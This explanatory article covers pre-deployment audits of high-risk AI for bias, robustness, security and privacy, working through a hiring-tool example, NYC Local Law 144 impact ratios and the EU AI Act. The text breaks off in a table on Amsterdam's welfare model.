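# Bias, robustness, security and privacy audits of high-risk AI before deployment

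## What a pre-deployment audit is and who requires one

A pre-deployment audit is a structured judgement, made before an AI system goes into use, of whether the evidence supports a stated claim about the system. Most audits concern high-risk systems, whose use the law treats as a serious risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers, flags welfare claims, supports a diagnosis or identifies suspects can count as high-risk. From December 2027, the European Union's AI Act will require the makers of many high-risk systems to show before release that the systems meet legal requirements. New York City's Local Law 144 already requires a bias audit of some hiring tools. Other audits are voluntary, done because a customer wants one before buying or a company wants to find faults before its users do.

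An employer might buy a tool to screen applications for warehouse supervisor jobs. The tool scores each CV from 0 to 100 and passes applicants with 60 or more to a recruiter. Before using it, the employer should ask four questions. Does the tool treat groups of applicants, such as women and men, differently? Does it still work when the inputs change, for example when CVs arrive as scans? Can someone attack it, perhaps by hiding text in a CV to raise the score? Does it reveal its training data, so that an outsider could work out whose CVs the vendor used to build it?

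Bias, robustness, security and privacy audits each need different evidence. For a bias audit, the auditor has to know which group each applicant belongs to. A robustness audit needs altered CVs, and a security audit needs a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do. For a privacy audit, the auditor has to know which records were in the training data and which were not. A tool can do well in one audit and badly in another, so knowing that it passed an audit is of very little use without knowing which one.

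### Tests, assessments and audits

People in the field use "test", "assessment" and "audit" loosely. A test produces an observation, such as "the tool selected 30 of the 40 qualified applicants". An assessment combines tests, documents and interviews to describe the system's condition, and it may not reach a verdict. An audit ends in a verdict on a claim. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an audit by the auditor's responsibilities, which are to judge whether the collected evidence is adequate for the stated objective and to spell out the scope and limits of that judgement. A conformity assessment is a legal procedure in which a provider shows that a system meets the requirements of a particular law before it goes on the market.

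Either the company that built a system or an outsider can do any of this work. The company knows the system best but also has the most to gain from a good result. An independent auditor has less at stake, though the company often pays the fee and controls what the auditor sees. Knowing who chose the claim to test, the data and the pass mark is at least as useful for judging a finished audit as knowing who signed the report.

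The contents of a good audit are still fairly unsettled. To define them for robustness, Owotogbe and colleagues searched 2,890 records, kept 74 papers, and drew from them 43 requirements that any robustness-auditing framework should support. They then asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement. About 81% of the 5,504 ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree", and 41 of the 43 requirements were strongly supported. The practitioners also left 586 substantive comments, which led the researchers to add a 44th requirement, on external components and suppliers. The ratings measure how sensible and practical the requirements seem to practitioners. Owotogbe and colleagues have not yet evaluated the list in real audits, so it is more useful for finding gaps in an audit than as evidence that an audit built on it will catch more faults.

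### Writing the claim

An audit claim names the system, the behaviour required, the conditions, and the criterion for passing. Owotogbe and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that must keep a minimum accuracy when random noise of a stated severity affects the pictures. If it passes, nobody has learned how it copes with fog or blur, because evidence about one kind of change does not carry over to the others. For the hiring tool, a claim might run like this:

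> Version 2.3 of the screening tool, running with the employer's CV reader and a cut-off score of 60, selects at least 80% of the qualified applicants for warehouse supervisor jobs when their CVs are scanned pages. The test set is 100 applications from the first half of 2026. Two recruiters have judged beforehand which applicants are qualified.

Almost every phrase in the claim prevents a specific misreading. It gives the version number because a retrained model may behave differently. It states the cut-off because lowering it to 50 could let more qualified people through without any improvement in the model. "Scanned pages" specifies the test condition. The 80% pass mark has to be written down before anyone runs the test, or people will tend to adjust it towards the result. No result could contradict a vaguer claim such as "the tool is robust".

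To check the claim, the auditor counts the four ways in which a yes-or-no prediction can turn out. The table of those counts is a confusion matrix. Suppose the 100 scanned applications give this one:

| | Tool selects | Tool rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 30 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 40 |
| Not qualified | 6 (false positives) | 54 (true negatives) | 60 |
| Total | 36 | 64 | 100 |

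Most of the numbers in a bias or robustness report come from dividing one of these cells by one of the totals:

- The base rate, the share of applicants who are in fact qualified, is 40 out of 100.
- The selection rate is 36 out of 100.
- The true positive rate, the share of qualified applicants whom the tool selects, is 30 out of 40, or 75%.
- The false positive rate is 6 out of 60, or 10%.
- Precision, the share of selected applicants who are qualified, is 30 out of 36, or about 83%.
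- Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right, is 84 out of 100.

The claim is about the true positive rate, which is 75%, so the tool falls short of the claimed 80%. Its accuracy is higher, at 84%, but a tool that rejected every applicant would still be 60% accurate here. Every measure here except the selection rate depends on the recruiters' judgement of who is qualified. If the recruiters undervalue experience from abroad, the table will include their mistake, and calculations based on the table can't reveal it.

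Forty qualified applicants is also a small sample. If a tool selects 30 of them, the 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method, a standard one for proportions) runs from about 60% to 86%, which includes the 80% pass mark. The claim should therefore state whether the measured rate or the bottom of the interval has to clear 80%. Otherwise, two competent auditors could report opposite verdicts on the same 100 applications. For example, a tool that selected 36 of the 40 would pass on its measured rate of 90% but fail on the bottom of its interval, which is about 77%. A tool that selected 360 of 400 would pass either way, because its interval starts at about 87%.

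Suppose the vendor had run the same model on the same applications as clean text, and it had selected 36 of the 40. The vendor's 90% and the employer's 75% would both be correct. The employer's figure is lower because the CV reader, a separate piece of software that turns scans into text, garbled some of the pages, and six qualified people fell below the cut-off.

This is why a result for the model alone does not cover the deployed system. Galdon Clavell (2023), in *Checklist for AI Auditing*, an expert's report for the European Data Protection Board and not the board's official position, separates three layers. The model is the trained algorithm. The system is the whole technology around it, including data pipelines and the screens that people use. The process runs from when a case enters the workflow to the decision and how people use it. In the hiring example, the process includes the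 recruiter, who might read every CV she receives or only the top five. Galdon Clavell argues that an audit should inspect the system in actual use, with the specific data and people involved, since even a very accurate model can do harm once an organisation uses it. Owotogbe and colleagues likewise note that robustness failures can come from interactions between components. The requirement on outside suppliers that their practitioners added would cover a bought-in CV reader.

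A model-level test is still useful because it costs less and helps to locate faults. Without the vendor's 90% result, the employer would not know whether the fault was in the model or the reader. But it is a mistake to treat a model-level test as evidence for a claim about the system.

### What access lets an auditor find

How much an auditor can discover depends on what the company opens up. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish black-box, white-box and outside-the-box access.

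With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs to the system and observes the outputs. This lets the auditor fill in a confusion matrix, compare selection rates between groups, check whether replacing a clean CV with a scanned one changes the output, and try some attacks. The auditor can only guess what caused the outputs and how the system would respond to inputs that nobody thought to try.

White-box access also lets an auditor see the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and its activations, which are the intermediate values it computes for each input. The auditor can then often calculate which small changes to an input would move the score most, whereas a black-box auditor has to find them by trial and error. Failing to find a successful attack is therefore weak evidence of security if the auditor could only send queries, and somewhat stronger evidence if the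 auditor had the weights.

Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, such as code, documentation, training data and the company's internal evaluation results. An auditor might discover that the hiring tool was trained on ten years of one firm's decisions, that the training set held almost no applicants over fifty, or that the vendor left a bad test result out of its summary. These problems would be hard to find by only querying the model. Privacy audits also rely on this material. In a membership inference test, an auditor guesses from a model's outputs whether a given record was in its training data, and needs the actual list of training records to score the guesses.

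White-box access is generally better than black-box access for security audits. For bias, however, an auditor who can query the system and read its full documentation may well be better placed than one who has only the weights. Largely for this reason, Galdon Clavell's procedure starts with documentation. The auditor first collects a model card (a summary of the model's purpose, data and measured performance) and then draws a map of the system. One of the checklist's questions is whether a digital signature covers the code and its accompanying files, which lets the auditor confirm that the software being tested is the same software the employer will install.

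### What software can run by itself

An automated assessment suite is software that runs a set of tests and reports the results. If it can query the model and has a labelled dataset that records each applicant's group, it can produce a confusion matrix for each group and calculate the differences between them. It can also add typos or noise to the inputs and repeat the measurements, run a library of known attacks, and attempt membership inference. Open-source libraries such as Fairlearn, for group comparisons, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, for attacks, supply many of the parts. Suites are fast and run each test the same way every time, so they are very good for comparing one version of a model with the next.

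Most of the judgement in an audit goes into choosing the test settings. The auditor must decide which groups to compare and who counts as qualified. The changes made to the inputs should be realistic, as typos in a CV are and some of the distortions that researchers use on photographs are not. The auditor must also decide whether to test against an applicant with one attempt or a rival firm with thousands. A test suite will produce a neat number even when these choices are unreasonable.

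Other parts of an audit can hardly be automated. *Assessing High-Risk Systems* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) sorts the checks relevant to the AI Act into tests, which measure how a system behaves, and controls, which establish whether documents, safeguards and procedures are in place. It also sorts them by whether they examine the data, the model, the development process or the final product. For technical robustness and safety, five of the seven methods are tests, including stress testing and checks on whether the system's confidence scores match its performance. For human oversight, all seven are controls. Software can confirm that an override button exists, but a person has to observe whether a recruiter rushing through 200 applications ever presses it.

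Even some of the methods that Buscemi and colleagues class as tests, as worded, only check whether a test took place. For red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, the assessor examines whether anyone conducts such testing. An assessor could complete this check without learning whether the attacks succeeded.

A commercial example shows how software and people fit together. The UK government's website carries an entry, dated 19 September 2023, on the audits of Holistic AI, a company that sells AI governance software and services. The company supplied the description itself, so it is evidence of what the firm offers and no evidence of how well the audits work. The entry sets out five categories of risk:

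- bias: unfair treatment of people or groups;
- privacy: leaks of personal or critical data;
- efficacy: performance too poor for the intended use;
- robustness: failure when conditions change or when someone attacks the system;
- explainability: workings that users and developers cannot follow.

Security has no category of its own here because attacks come under robustness. A buyer who sees "robustness: low risk" would have to ask whether anyone attacked the system or only tested it on unusual data.

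The work has four steps. In triage, the firm's team documents the system with the client and assigns it a risk level. In assessment, the team examines it against one or more of the five categories. In mitigation, the firm recommends fixes, which may be technical or concern governance and documentation. In assurance, the firm declares that the system conforms to a standard, practice or regulation set beforehand. People carry out each step, using metrics and thresholds that depend on the system's outputs and context.

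The client decides which categories the audit covers, so a report may contain no privacy findings only because the client didn't pay for a privacy audit. The firm can also give conditional assurance while fixes are still outstanding. According to the entry, the firm's level of access to the system could limit how deep an audit goes.

### What EU law requires before release

The AI Act puts most of its duties on providers, the companies that develop a system or have it developed and put it on the market under their own name. Organisations that use the system are deployers. In the hiring example, the vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer. Three of the Act's articles matter most for testing before release.

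Article 9 requires a provider to run a risk management process over the whole life of the system. The provider must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the system before release against metrics and thresholds set in advance. In effect, the provider has to write something close to an audit claim. Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider must also examine the data for bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the 2026 amendments also widen the legal basis for using sensitive personal data for that purpose. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, with consistent performance in all of them. Its cybersecurity requirements cover tampering with training data,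 inputs crafted to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. Most of the law on personal data, however, is in the General Data Protection Regulation.

None of the three articles contains a number. Buscemi and colleagues point out that phrases such as "appropriate accuracy" and "reasonably foreseeable misuse" have no meaning until someone interprets them for a particular use. The penalties are more definite. A provider that breaches its obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, generally whichever is higher.

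For most of the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including employment, education, credit and law enforcement, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. The exception is biometrics, which covers remote identification, categorisation of people by their bodily features, and emotion recognition. A provider of these systems may assess itself only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover the requirements. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out such assessments. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, reflects the same division. Its new list of system types for which a body can seek designation includes biometric systems and regulated products, but not hiring or credit. So the vendor of the CV tool will be able to write the claim, run the tests and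 declare conformity without an outsider.

AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, follows the assessment procedure in the product's own legislation. That procedure often involves a notified body, but the amending regulation clarifies that adding high-risk AI to a product does not automatically trigger a third-party assessment. Manufacturers can still rely on harmonised standards instead where product law allows it.

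None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems. The amending regulation, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, was published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026. It moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems of Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. According to the law firm Cooley, this exemption applies by type and model, so a vendor could keep selling new copies of an unchanged tool. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, such as those used in welfare and policing, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the systems have not changed.

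The recitals to the amending regulation cite late technical standards and slow national preparations as reasons for the delay. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that the Commission requests from the European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks a finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes its reference in the Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a system which follows the standard meets the requirements the standard covers. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed an April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025.

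One standard, EN 18286, has been adopted. Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for quality management systems in organisations that provide AI. It deals with how a company organises its work, so a vendor could follow it fully and still have to decide for itself whether selecting 75% of qualified applicants is good enough.

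The standards closer to that question are further behind. In July 2026, Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) listed the drafts on risk management and cybersecurity as open for public comment, and those on bias and data quality as still with the Commission, with public consultation expected in September. According to European Parliament Research's October update, every standard except EN 18286 was still in development. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness in the drafting process (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

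## Running a bias audit

The European standards on bias are still in draft, but New York City has prescribed a bias calculation for hiring tools since July 2023. Local Law 144 bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants who live in the city before using the tool to assess them. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and sets out the steps of the calculation in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023).

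The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. It would cover the warehouse employer's screening tool, because applicants who score under 60 never reach a recruiter. If the recruiter read every CV and gave the score no more weight than work experience, the same software would need no audit.

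### From applicants to an impact ratio

The auditor first chooses between historical data, which record how the tool treated real candidates, and test data, which are any other data. The auditor must use historical data unless there is too little for a "statistically significant" audit. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has not defined that phrase. Its FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), sets no requirements for test data, except that the published summary must explain where they came from. An employer that has never used the tool, like the one in the warehouse example, can rely on other employers' historical data or on test data. An employer that already uses the tool can rely on pooled data only if it contributes its own.

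Next, the auditor sorts applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, using the categories of a federal reporting form. The department's worked examples have two categories for sex and seven for race and ethnicity, which makes 14 combined groups and 23 groups in all. The department forbids inferred data, so the auditor can't guess someone's sex from a first name. The auditor separately counts applicants whose sex or race is unknown. The auditor may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but has to justify this and still report the group's size and selection rate.

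The auditor then calculates each group's selection rate and divides it by the rate of the most-selected group. The result is the group's impact ratio. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, a study of the audits published under the law, illustrate the calculation with 100 men and 100 women, of whom 50 men and 40 women advance:

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
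|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Women | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0.80 |

Some tools only give scores, and the employer sets the cut-off. For these tools, the auditor uses the scoring rate instead of the selection rate. The scoring rate is the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample, and the auditor divides it in the same way.

Finally, the employer publishes a summary of the results on the jobs section of its website. The summary must include the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of people in the unknown category, and each group's size, rate and impact ratio. The employer also has to publish the date it began using the tool. It must give applicants at least ten business days' notice, with instructions for requesting an alternative selection process, although it doesn't have to offer one.

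Anyone who receives such a summary should first check that the tables agree with each other. The worked example in the department's own rule fails this check. Its race table shows 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants selected, for an impact ratio of 0.97. In the table that combines race and sex, the two Hispanic rows add up to 172 of 395, which would give a ratio of about 0.84. Missing sex data can't explain the gap, because the race table has 32 more selections but only 13 more applicants.

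### No passing score

Local Law 144 does not set a minimum acceptable impact ratio. According to the department's FAQ, employers need not take any specific action because of an audit's results. One of the rule's worked examples, for a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", shows an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women without further comment. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, and the department refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights. Illinois includes the prohibition in its AI rules, through amendments in force since January 2026 that ban discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

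Most people therefore judge the ratios by the four-fifths rule. Under US federal guidelines, enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, calls this "merely a rule of thumb". Neither a ratio of 0.75 nor one of 0.85 settles whether illegal discrimination occurred.

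The women's ratio of 0.80 is exactly at the threshold, so it does not breach the rule. If one fewer woman had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.78 and the tool would have looked suspect.

The ratio also doesn't account for who is qualified. One commenter in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* objected that the audit equates bias with differences in scores between groups. The objection is fair because groups of applicants can differ in their qualifications, which error-based fairness measures are meant to take into account. But the city's calculation doesn't require anyone to judge who is qualified, so a recruiter's biased judgement of qualifications can't distort it.

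### Sampling error

An employer running an audit before deployment wants to know how the tool will treat future applicants, and 200 people are a small sample of them. A confidence interval shows how much the ratio could vary by chance. The usual method works with the logarithm of the ratio, because ratios spread unevenly around their true value. Its standard error depends on each group's rejection rate and number of people selected:

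> √(0.60/40 + 0.50/50) = √0.025 ≈ 0.158

The 0.60 and 0.50 are the shares of women and men the tool rejected. Multiplying 0.158 by 1.96 gives 0.31, the margin for a 95% interval on the logarithmic scale. The logarithm of 0.8 is about −0.22, so the interval runs from −0.53 to 0.09. Converted back to ordinary ratios, it runs from about 0.59 to 1.09.

These data therefore fit both a tool that selects women at three-fifths of the men's rate and one that slightly favours women. An auditor who reports "0.80, no breach of the four-fifths rule" has done the city's calculation correctly but learned very little about the tool.

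A larger sample narrows the interval but may not settle whether the tool meets the four-fifths rule. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women and the same selection rates, the interval would be about 0.73 to 0.88. The auditor could then be fairly confident that the tool selects women at a lower rate, but still couldn't tell whether the true ratio is above or below 0.8. With 10,000 people in each group, a ratio of 0.95 would be clearly different from 1 but would easily pass the four-fifths rule.

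Chance can also make a fair tool look biased. Suppose a tool's true selection rate is 50% for both men and women. In a sample of 100 men and 100 women, one sex will have an impact ratio below 0.8 about 11% of the time. A city audit can have 23 groups, many of them small, so there are many more chances for a false alarm. In one of the department's examples, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, and their impact ratio is 0.79. One more selection would raise it to 0.90.

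The 2% exclusion covers only some of these cases because it depends on a group's share of the data, not its absolute size. The 17 Native American women come from a sample of over 2,500 people, so an auditor could leave them out. The "culture fit" example has only 168 people, so the auditor has to include a group of four.

The audit plan should state in advance the smallest group whose ratio will count towards the verdict. The city doesn't require confidence intervals, but an auditor can add them because the city's requirements are minimums.

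### Missing data

Applicants often decline to give their sex or race. Suppose the tool also assessed 30 people of unknown sex. The city's calculation leaves them out, so the published ratio is still 0.80, with a note that the data exclude 30 people.

Gerchick and colleagues calculate how far such people could move the ratio. They assign everyone in the unknown category to one group, then work out that group's rate if the tool had rejected all of them and if it had selected all of them. For the women, the results are:

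- lowest selection rate: 40 / (100 + 30) = 30.8%;
- highest selection rate: (40 + 30) / (100 + 30) = 53.8%.

Dividing both by the men's 50% gives bounds of about 0.62 and 1.08. At the upper bound, women would have the highest selection rate, so a city audit would give them a ratio of 1 and the men a ratio of 0.93.

These bounds do not include sampling error. If all 30 were women whom the tool had rejected, the 95% interval would start at about 0.45. If it had selected all 30, the interval would end at about 1.39.

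The applicants who skipped the question are probably not all women. A milder assumption is that they have the same mix of men and women as the applicants who answered. Fifteen of the 30 would then be women, and the bounds would narrow to about 0.70 and 0.96. However, people who skip the question may differ from those who answer it. After reviewing the literature on how employers collect demographic data, Gerchick and colleagues judged that the two groups were unlikely to have the same mix in practice.

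An auditor can often do better than either assumption because the tool's decisions about the 30 people are on record. Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing the selection rate of applicants who gave no demographic data. If 12 of the 30 had advanced and all 30 were women, the women's rate would be 52 out of 130, or 40%, and the ratio would still be 0.80. But the uncertainty remains, because the ratio would fall to 0.61 if the 12 who advanced were men and the other 18 were women. Collecting more complete data before the audit is a better remedy.

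### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues searched for every audit published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. The department keeps no central collection, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours looking through employers' careers pages, job descriptions and privacy policies. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations. Eleven firms had carried out the audits, which covered tools from 22 vendors. The researchers could find audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

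Of the 116 audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined. Of the individual tables of results, 23% had a ratio below 0.8. In 41% of those tables, a group of non-white applicants had a rate below four-fifths of a white group's. The other 59% showed no clear pattern in which group did worse.

In 83% of the audits, the auditor lacked race or sex for some applicants, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues applied the calculation above to the audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants. If all the unknown applicants belonged to one group, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the milder assumption about the mix of unknown applicants, the figure was 28%. These percentages show how many of the published ratios are too uncertain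 to rule out a breach of the four-fifths rule, not how many tools breach it.

Auditors also calculated impact ratios differently. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1. The definition rules this out, because no group can have a higher rate than the most-selected group. Most of these came from DCI Consulting Group's audits of tools made by the vendor HireVue. Because of how DCI combined data, the comparison group was sometimes not the most-selected group. In another case, the auditor appears to have ignored groups under 2% when choosing the comparison group, but then published a ratio for one of them.

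For two of the tools, a high selection rate was bad for applicants. One was a plagiarism detector, which "selects" applicants suspected of cheating. Gerchick and colleagues left both tools out of their analysis of the ratios. An auditor should write down whether selection helps or harms the applicant before calculating any ratios.

The sources of the data were a more basic problem. About 75% of the 44 reports used historical data and 16% used test data. The researchers couldn't tell which kind the other 9% used. Some auditors created test data by giving imaginary applicants scores from a random-number function. These scores contain no information about the tool, so with enough imaginary applicants the groups will have about equal results, however the tool treats real applicants. Other test data produced identical selection rates for every group.

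Historical data can mislead too, because auditors may pool results from several employers and from different kinds of job. Suppose the employer in the example, whose impact ratio is 0.80, shares an audit with a larger firm where 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women advance. In the pooled data, 500 of 1,000 men and 490 of 1,000 women advance, and the impact ratio is 0.98. Both employers could post this figure, which would hide the smaller employer's gap from its applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results, which they call silent duplicates, in reports from different employers. The reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted on HireVue tools seemed to share some underlying analyses.

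The scoring rate has a similar weakness, because it counts people who score above the median and employers rarely set their cut-off there. Suppose 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women score above the median, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 20 people, and 15 of them are men, the ratio falls to 0.33. An audit at the median would miss this, so the auditor should test the cut-off that the employer intends to use and a few on either side.

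Many reports also lacked details that a reader needs to interpret the numbers. The researchers couldn't find the date of first use in 86% of audits, although the law requires employers to publish it, and they couldn't identify the job in 62%. Some auditors and vendors still drew broad conclusions. One declared that tools had "passed" even though it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Another showed a row of green lights based only on test data.

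Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations for future laws. They want regulators to keep a public archive, require a standard machine-readable format, and make employers register an audit before deployment, and they want audits to cover characteristics such as disability, age and pregnancy. An auditor can follow several of the other recommendations without waiting for a law, by stating the tool's version, explaining how the data were combined, and publishing bounds for missing data. Although the city does not require it, an auditor with access to the tool could also swap the names on otherwise identical CVs, as researchers have done with language models.

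### Counting ratios and counting audits

An earlier study, *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), seems much more reassuring. In it, 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 with audit reports and 13 with notices to applicants. According to Gerchick and colleagues, the study collected 13 distinct reports containing 386 impact ratios, 96% of which were above 0.8.

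That 96% is a share of ratios, while the 53% from Gerchick and colleagues is a share of audits. A single low ratio is enough to put an audit among the 53%. In the earlier study, about 15 of the 386 ratios (4%) were low, enough for each of the 13 reports to have at least one if they were spread evenly.

A rough calculation shows that the two findings are compatible, so a vendor who advertises the 96% and a critic who cites the 53% can both be telling the truth. A full audit has 23 ratios, three of which are 1 by definition because they belong to the most-selected group in each table. If each of the other 20 independently had a 4% chance of being below 0.8, about 56% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. The close match with 53% is partly luck, because ratios within an audit are not independent and the two studies used different samples.

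Neither figure describes all the hiring tools in New York. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, and Wright and colleagues suggest that this discretion may help explain why the published ratios look so good. An employer might commission an audit, dislike the result and keep it private. The employer could also give the tool's score less weight so that the law no longer applies.

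An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is one of these cases or uses no such tool. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that visibly comply, but not those that break the law.

### Enforcement

The department could in principle find out what researchers can't. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller concluded enforcement was "ineffective". The department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

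The 17 are possible violations, not companies. Timko and Schmidt, who write for DCI, a seller of these audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the possible violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. The 32 companies came from Cornell University and American Civil Liberties Union lists of employers with published audits. The comparison is good evidence that the department's checks were weak, but it doesn't cover employers that published no audit.

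Finding those employers depended mostly on complaints, but 75% of the test complaints that the Comptroller's staff phoned in to the city's 311 helpline never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. According to DLA Piper's summary, the department also didn't use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office when judging possible violations, though it could have done both. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but they are unlikely to deter an employer that does not expect anyone to check.

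The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better handling of complaints, more technical help and closer reviews of published audits. But it declined to study why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. Those refusals matter because applicants rejected by a tool usually can't tell that the employer should have published an audit.

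The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), it also has more money, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In October 2026, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. The department is therefore better equipped to check hiring audits than it was during the Comptroller's review. But much of its recent work concerns prices and subscriptions, and it is not yet clear how much of the new capacity will go to enforcing Local Law 144.

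The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study and a public report on how algorithmic and automated employment decision tools affect employees. The study could fill some of the gaps that null compliance leaves if the researchers can get information that employers have not published.

### The case for the law

The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes Local Law 144 as the first law of its kind in the United States, and some of the law's flaws are those of a first attempt. The law created a market for independent auditors and required them to compare groups by race and sex combined, which can reveal gaps that don't appear when race and sex are analyzed separately. It also put audit results on public websites, whereas a federal regulator would normally see such results only after someone complained of discrimination.

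Much of the criticism depends on that transparency. Gerchick and colleagues could calculate bounds for missing data because employers must publish how many applicants fall into the unknown category. The department added this requirement after public comments on an earlier draft of the rule. Without it, readers would have seen the same impact ratios without knowing how many people they left out.

Not setting a passing score is also defensible. A fixed threshold of 0.8 would fail some fair tools by chance, especially those with small groups of applicants. It would also give employers another reason to hide bad results, since a published low ratio could already help someone sue them. Wright and colleagues note that no federal body has offered employers protection from liability for what they disclose.

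The law was meant to inform applicants and encourage employers and vendors to use fairer tools. Wright and colleagues found that the audits were hard to find and hard for ordinary job seekers to use, so the law has not informed applicants very well. It is unknown whether tools have become fairer. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023, but only 13 had a successor from 2024, and some successors appeared to use data from the same period as the earlier report. Many reports lacked a version number, so a change in the impact ratio could have come from a new model, new applicants or a different way of combining the data.

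## Choosing a fairness measure

New York's calculation doesn't measure whether a tool's selections were correct. An auditor who knows which ones were correct can also compare the tool's mistakes between groups, but different ways of doing so can give opposite results for the same model and the same people. The city of Amsterdam encountered this problem with Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The case is unusually well documented. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city gave journalists the model and its documentation, then ran their tests on its own records, which privacy law barred it from sharing.

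### How Smart Check worked

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may request bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to city figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find problems in a higher share of those it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

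The most detailed technical account is Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that people can inspect fairly easily. It calculated a risk score from 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in a public list of government algorithms, also mentions income and housing situation. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features that can stand in for ethnicity, such as postcodes.

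The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56. An enforcement employee then checked whether the application merited investigation, a second employee investigated it, and a third made the final decision. A "positive" here is therefore an application worth investigating, which is a much broader category than fraud.

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, more than half of which were labelled "worth investigating". Caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. The training data therefore came from people someone had already suspected, and the city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation.

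### Four measures of the same model

Lighthouse Reports compared the first version's results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality. In the table, TP, FP and TN stand for true positives, false positives and true negatives.

| Measure | Calculation | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | (TP + FP) / everyone in the group | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | 33.33% | 39.60% |
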